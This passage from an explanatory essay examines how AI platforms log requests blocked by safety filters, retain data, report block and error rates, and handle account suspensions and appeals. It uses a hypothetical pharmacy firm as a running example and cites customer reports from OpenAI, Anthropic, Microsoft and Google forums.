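Next, the firm uses the request IDs to look up what its app had sent. Each week, 20,000 requests included a page from the toxicology database. The filter blocked 150 of these in the first week (0.75%) and 890 in the second (4.45%). Among the 30,000 weekly requests without a page, blocks rose only from 100 to 110. The firm can now shorten the attached pages, and it can complain to Example AI that almost all the additional blocks were on requests that included one.

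This is strong evidence but not proof. If the firm had also changed how it attaches pages that Monday, it couldn't tell from the log which change was responsible. It would have to resend some of the first week's requests in their original form to see whether version 13 blocked them, which it could do only if it had kept the text.

### Storing content, metadata or a hash

A pharmacist may type a patient's name, age and illness into a question. A log that stores blocked requests in full would collect many such details, mostly from people who did nothing wrong. It would also be a convenient target for thieves because it would hold the most sensitive questions in one place. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose, and a company can count blocks by filter version without storing anyone's medical history.

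The log could instead hold only metadata, such as the nine fields above. A third option is to add a hash to the metadata. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can turn the hash back into the text.

| Later task | Full content | Metadata only | Metadata and a hash |
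|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a filter blocked a certain case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure blocks before and after an update | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that a disputed text is the one blocked | Yes | No | Yes, if someone kept an exact copy |
| Judge whether the block was a mistake | Usually | No | Only with that copy |
| Run the request through a newer filter | Yes | No | Only with that copy |

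A plain hash doesn't protect a request that someone can guess. Suppose an app asks "Is it safe to take X with Y?" in fixed wording and covers 2,000 medicines, which allows about four million questions. Someone who stole the log and knew the wording could hash all of them in seconds and look for matches. A keyed hash also depends on a secret number, the key, and prevents this as long as the key is stored separately from the log.

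Metadata can be sensitive too. An entry showing that a self-harm filter blocked a named pharmacist's request may reveal something about her health, or lead her manager to suspect something that isn't true. Hospitals that use the app should get totals, and only a few people at the firm should be able to look up an individual. The firm should record who does so. Anthropic offers eligible customers a similar record of access to the data it retains.

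### Who should hold the content

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and they may include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. The documentation describes zero data retention as excluding the customer's content from these logs, so OpenAI may still keep some classifier results. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice.

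Anthropic went further with Fable 5 and required 30 days of retention for all traffic, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it analyses each request separately and then discards it, because attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. That is a good reason for a platform to be able to analyse past requests, but a weaker reason for it to hold them itself.

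Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. If those systems flag a pharmacist's question by mistake, Anthropic could therefore keep her patient's details for more than 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now plan to leave the content with the customer. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would keep activity data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and send any flags straight to the customer. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the autumn, and offered eligible customers zero data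 retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until then.

These arrangements suit banks, several of which helped design Anthropic's. They may be harder for a small pharmacy firm to manage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to handle the alerts. The systems also look for patterns of misuse, so the firm would still need its own log of individual blocked requests.

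If only the customer has the text, the platform can't review a disputed block until the customer shares it, and even then can't be sure the customer hasn't changed it. For some Claude models, Google can send tamper-proof copies of prompts and answers to Anthropic as they happen. That solves the problem but gives up the privacy of leaving the text only with the customer. The platform could preserve more of that privacy by storing a keyed hash of the text with the metadata when it blocks a request, while the customer keeps the text itself. If the customer contested the block, it would send the text, and the platform would recalculate the hash and check that it matched the stored one.

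The two kinds of data also need different time limits. Thirty days is probably long enough to keep the text of an uncontested block, and either side should be able to extend this when a dispute begins. The metadata should be kept for at least six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems, because a firm may need to compare several filter versions. Deployers should set these limits themselves because some logging tools don't. Amazon, for example, stores invocation logs until the deployer deletes the logging configuration.

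### Reports of block and error rates

Some of the public's questions about a filter can be answered without individual records. A platform could publish how often its filter blocks requests and how often the filter is wrong, but both figures depend heavily on how the platform counts blocks and errors.

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% for Fable 5 was a share of sessions. If a session contains 20 requests and the filter blocks 0.25% of requests at random, about 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one block. A platform could truthfully publish either number, although the session figure is almost 20 times the request figure.

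Error rates vary even more. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, and 91% of its blocks were mistakes. The first figure helps a deployer decide whether to use the model, while the second is more useful for deciding how to treat a blocked user. A report should give both for each category and filter version, with the number of requests behind them. It should also give the dates of filter updates, which would have saved the pharmacy firm much of its investigation.

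Someone has to read a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were blocked by mistake. Counting successful appeals is easier but less reliable, because most people who lose a few minutes to a wrong block won't bother to appeal. Under zero data retention, the platform has no sample to read, so it would have to ask customers to review some of their own blocks and report the totals. Customers have a reason to call a block a mistake, and the platform has a reason to call it correct, so an outside auditor should check some of the same requests.

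The platform should also give each deployer its own figures privately. A pharmacy firm with a rate of 2.3% could then see that its problem is unusual if the average across all customers is 0.4%. In small categories, the platform should publish only broad ranges, since an exact count could reveal what a single large customer is working on.

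## Suspensions and appeals

A high block rate can lead a platform to suspend a deployer's account. When Example AI updated its biology filter, blocks of the pharmacy firm's requests rose from 250 a week to 1,000, although the firm's customers kept asking the same kinds of question. If Example AI suspended deployers at 500 blocks a week, the update alone would have put the firm over the limit.

### OpenAI's steps

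OpenAI publishes the most detailed procedure. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets a warning and usually seven days to stop before it loses access to the model. OpenAI doesn't specify how many requests count as "repeatedly". Publishing the number would help attackers stay just below it, but without it an honest firm can't tell how close it is to losing access.

If the firm sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead cut off a single user after a "high confidence policy violation". It currently looks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, the fields a hospital pharmacist would ask about. Even with identifiers, repeated violations can end access for everyone at the firm.

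The narrower penalty is also harder to undo. OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and does not say why. If it blocks the pharmacist by mistake, the firm could restore her access only by giving her a new identifier. But OpenAI also tells deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the firm would be giving her the same workaround it is supposed to deny attackers. If a hospital ward shares one login, a single block would cut off the whole ward.

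The cybersecurity rules are milder. OpenAI describes those restrictions as temporary, and the seven days here are how long a restriction lasts, not a grace period before it starts. The whole organisation may lose access if the deployer sends no identifiers, but if the deployer does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, "after human review and warnings". The documentation doesn't mention human review or warnings for restrictions on the whole organisation, which has more to lose. A deployer can ask support to restore access sooner, but OpenAI sets no deadline for a reply.

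OpenAI can now send these decisions to a deployer's software. *Webhook Events* lists one event for a warning about a safety identifier and another for a deactivation. Each event contains only a case ID, which the deployer uses to fetch the case. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, the case includes the identifier, the type of notice, the time and a reason, which can be null. It doesn't include a request ID, although OpenAI's alerts about agents include one.

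The firm can therefore find the pharmacist but not the question. If she sent 300 questions that month, the firm could start with any that a filter visibly blocked, but OpenAI may also have counted risky requests that it answered.

### The other platforms

Anthropic warns API customers based on account-wide thresholds, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A warning could therefore reflect one persistent user or hundreds of users with one odd question each, which call for opposite responses. Customers can contest a warning by email. A banned user has to log in to reach the appeal form, and a member of a suspended organisation can click "Request a review". Anthropic sets no deadline and says replies are slow because of a recent launch and more email than usual.

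Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system that scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and any signs that it is intentional, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. By default, an AI model then does a second review. A Microsoft employee may step in if the automated review's confidence is too low or it isn't available. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, except when the abuse is severe or recurring.

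Customers with very sensitive data can apply to keep Microsoft's staff from reading it. Microsoft cautions that detection may then be less accurate. A hospital that does this to protect its patients' privacy also loses the human reviewer who might have recognised its questions about poisons as clinical.

Google's documented steps look the mildest. Its employees may check flagged content and correct the classification. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may then email the customer to understand what they are doing, or temporarily limit or suspend their use.

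| Procedure | Warning | Time limit | Human review before the penalty | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Error and email | Usually seven days to stop | Not mentioned | Link in the email, or a form |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Promised only when one user loses access | Restriction lasts seven days | Promised only when one user loses access | Support |
| Anthropic | Yes, by account-wide thresholds | None stated | Not mentioned | Email, form or review button |
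| Microsoft | Email, usually with a chance to respond | 24 hours in some warnings | Only if automated review falls short | Reply to the notice, or support |
| Google | Possible email | None stated | Possible | Objection button in the cloud console |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't promise on these pages to show the customer the requests that caused the penalty.

### Warnings without the requests

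Some replies from support staff confirm that customers who ask for the requests that triggered a warning may not get them. In *Urgent*, a copy of what appears to be an OpenAI support email from February 2025, Briggs told a developer that OpenAI had reinstated their organisation but "cannot provide specific examples" of what had triggered the warning. Briggs suggested that the cause might be prohibited content, something the users or the model wrote, or the way the developer had built the app, which covers almost every possible cause. The developer had the account back but still didn't know whether anything needed fixing.

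Powell's team, which also asked in vain for the offending prompt, was under time pressure. Microsoft's warning set out three levels of penalty. At the lowest, Microsoft slows the customer's requests and allows 24 hours to correct the behaviour. At the second, it can suspend the affected resource, and at the third, every model under the customer's subscription. A moderator eventually announced that Microsoft would restore Powell's resource on 9 October, 13 days after the team asked for help.

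The 24 hours can run out before anyone answers. Bair (2026), in *Azure Foundry ImageGenAbuse AUP Issue*, asked on a Friday evening how to lift a suspension warning from an image service that customers were already using. A Microsoft moderator replied on Monday, about 64 hours later. The moderator wrote that Bair couldn't remove the warning directly, and should log the filter's results, tighten the service's own checks and then appeal. That was sensible advice, but it came too late for the deadline. (Bair was asking on a public forum, and paid support may be faster.)

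Even the stated cause can be misleading. Microsoft blocked a company that was load-testing its service the day before a launch. The error cited behaviour that might violate the content policy, without naming a category. A moderator told Vidibor (2025), in *AzureOpenAI Error*, that a sudden burst of legitimate requests can look like abuse. If that was the cause, reading the content policy would not have helped.

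Some ban notices contain even less. In one email, which a user posted in *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), OpenAI cites only "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies". In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan describes being banned in March 2026 without warning or mention of a particular policy. The developer answered questions from an AI support agent and appealed. OpenAI rejected the appeal within 24 hours and ruled out further appeals. A user banned in July reports in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI rejected their appeal without explanation.

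Google's customers complain more about silence. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a customer says Google promised an answer within two business days but still had not replied after more than two weeks. Another, in *Request for Manual Review*, found no warning, reason or appeal button in the console, only an error telling them to contact support. Eduzone started the thread *Access to Google Cloud Platform has been restricted. why?*, where a participant pointed to the objection button. A second customer replied that they had already submitted two appeals and heard nothing.

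Posts by banned customers are good evidence that unexplained suspensions happen, but they can't show how common these suspensions are or how many were mistakes. Banned customers have a reason to present themselves as innocent, and those who win a quick appeal seldom write about it.

### Penalties for someone else's request

A deployer may lose its account over a request it didn't write. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in the UK who runs consumer apps suspects that users in restricted countries caused the ban. The developer can't control where all the users are, and offers to block whole regions if OpenAI wants that. A deployer that doesn't know which user caused a ban has good reason to overreact like this and block people who did nothing wrong.

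The request may not have come from the deployer's users. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company banned over child safety writes that it used OpenAI only for chat, search and recommendations on its website. It suspects that someone stole one of its API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model). Its appeal failed. OpenAI asks people who appeal for the dates of any suspected break-in, but the company could hardly give them without knowing when the forbidden requests arrived. With a time and a request ID, it could have checked within minutes whether its own server had sent them.

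The penalty can also extend beyond the product. One user reports in *Account banned with no warning, no explanation* that a ban on their company's organisation also ended their personal ChatGPT subscription. Vetalsmirnov, in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, lost ChatGPT access along with a small API account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. That makes sense for someone planning an attack, but it is much harder to justify for a developer whose only link to the request is that a stranger typed it into their app.

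The pharmacist is in an even weaker position. OpenAI asks for a user ID and an organisation ID with an appeal, and she has neither because she has never been OpenAI's customer. Only the firm can appeal for her. It may not want to, since she is one user among thousands and the firm's own access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. If it simply closes her account, she may never learn that another company made the decision.

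### Why platforms limit appeals

Platforms publish little about why they limit appeals. Anthropic mentions its volume of email, and volume is a real difficulty. A platform might suspend 10,000 accounts, 500 of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly suspended customers and 10% of the others appeal, the platform receives 1,200 appeals, 950 of them from people it was right to suspend. Reviewing all 1,200 at half an hour each would take 600 hours.

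Those 950 people lose nothing by appealing and can invent any story they like. If the platform restored every account during an appeal, an attacker could gain days of extra access by filing one. Detailed replies would also show attackers which requests led to the suspension. These risks are a reasonable argument for limiting repeat appeals and keeping dangerous accounts closed in the meantime, but a poor one for refusing a first appeal without looking at the evidence.

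OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't say how many appeals they receive or how many succeed on the pages where they explain suspensions. A company might report totals elsewhere, but a success rate is easy to misread. If the reviewers in this example correct every mistake they see, 21% of appeals succeed, although only 5% of the suspensions were wrong. If they automatically reject every appeal, the success rate is zero and all 500 customers stay locked out. A low rate can therefore mean that few suspensions were wrong or that reviewers rejected valid appeals, and, as with ordinary blocks, only checking a random sample would show which.

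### Which parts of an appeal matter most

The evidence a platform gives a suspended customer probably matters most, because the rest of the appeal depends on it. A customer that receives the times and request IDs can look up the text in its own log, check whether a key was stolen, and explain, for example, why a pharmacist asked about lethal doses. Without them, it can only assure the platform that it is honest, which an attacker would do too. The platform wouldn't have to reveal a score or a threshold, or send the text, since the customer wrote it. An attacker would learn which requests the platform had noticed, but much less conveniently than from an instant refusal, because the account is already closed. The platform could still withhold the times and IDs if they would expose a police investigation.

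A business whose customers depend on it daily next needs a deadline for the platform to answer appeals. Under the cybersecurity rules, an answer on the eighth day comes too late because the restriction has already ended. A deadline for the platform is also useful before the penalty starts. Powell's team would have had a fair chance to comply if Microsoft's 24 hours had begun only when the team knew which prompts to change.

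How much a human reviewer helps depends on what they can see and do. OpenAI already has trained staff assess accounts that its systems flag for violence in ChatGPT, because automated systems can miss context. It also reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", though an appeal is supposed to find mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence and the same policy will tend to agree with the filter, but one who also knows that the firm sells to hospitals, and has the authority to overrule the filter, could decide differently. For a clear technical error, such as a filter that flagged every message containing "hello", software could restore the accounts faster than any reviewer.

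Correcting the record is easy to overlook once the account works again. If the mistaken flags still count, the firm starts close to the limit, and its next few false positives could get it suspended again. This is more serious under Microsoft's rules, because customers may lose the chance to explain themselves when abuse is "recurring". If Microsoft never deleted a mistaken first finding, a second one could look like a repeat offence. At OpenAI, correcting the record would also require a way to unblock an identifier.

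Telling people that a filter has been repaired helps those who never appealed. If one hospital complains about Example AI's update and the platform fixes the filter, the other hospitals won't know that their flags were wrong, or that they can stop avoiding questions about poisons, unless the platform tells them. It can find them by searching its records for the faulty version. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, a thinly sourced news report, describes something similar in June 2026. It also mentions users whose appeals were rejected almost immediately by an automated system. If the report is right, those among them who were locked out by the bug had valid appeals, but got their accounts back only because OpenAI found the fault itself.
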